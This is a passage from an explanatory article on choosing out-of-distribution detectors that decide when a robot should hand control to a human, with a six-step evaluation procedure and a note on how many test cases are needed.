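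A gate can also use risk to decide which novel inputs warrant a call. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) uses estimates of both novelty and the risk of failure to decide when to switch a robot to human control, and sets the thresholds while the robot operates. Its novelty score, the disagreement among several copies of the control network, could be compared with L and D.

### A test for the agent's own environment

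A builder can compare detectors in six steps:

1. **Decide what the gate should stop.** A familiar object in new lighting may need no help. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their benchmark that counts blurred or restyled images of known classes as familiar, and every method found it much harder. Recording whether the agent fails on each input keeps harmless novelty separate from the cases that matter.
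2. **Create graded shifts in the agent's environment.** For a kitchen robot, a near shift might be a new kind of dish on the usual table, and a far shift might be a different room or a damaged camera. The grades should be fixed before anyone computes a novelty score, so that detector performance cannot influence them.
3. **Use the network that will run in the agent, and compute every score from the same runs.** For networks with standard training, Krumpl and colleagues consider the leading methods on established benchmarks a reasonable starting point. For more elaborate training, they recommend methods such as KNN, Gram matrices and relative Mahalanobis distance, or a test tailored to the network. Retraining the network calls for a new comparison.
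4. **Hold out whole kinds of shift.** Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed an evaluation with three datasets because the novelties used for tuning may differ from those in use. Here, new dishes and one damaged camera could serve for choosing settings and detectors, while new tools and another room serve for the final test.
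5. **Set thresholds on separate familiar runs.** The false-stop limit should apply to whole runs and fit the supervisor's time. Steps from one run should never appear in both the calibration and test sets, because they are too similar.
6. **Report near and far catch rates separately.** After discarding any detector that another beats on both, the builder can apply the costs and the plausible range of near shares. The either-fires gate belongs in the comparison too, with its actual overlap in catches and false stops. The held-out shifts then serve for one final test of the chosen gate.

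Detecting a smaller difference between detectors takes more test cases. With 100 independent near novelties per detector, the 15-point gap between L and D would be a little over twice its standard error. At similar catch rates, a 3-point gap would need about 2,500 near novelties per detector to be equally clear. Testing both detectors on the same inputs reduces that number if they tend to catch the same ones. Many steps from one run still count as little more than one case.
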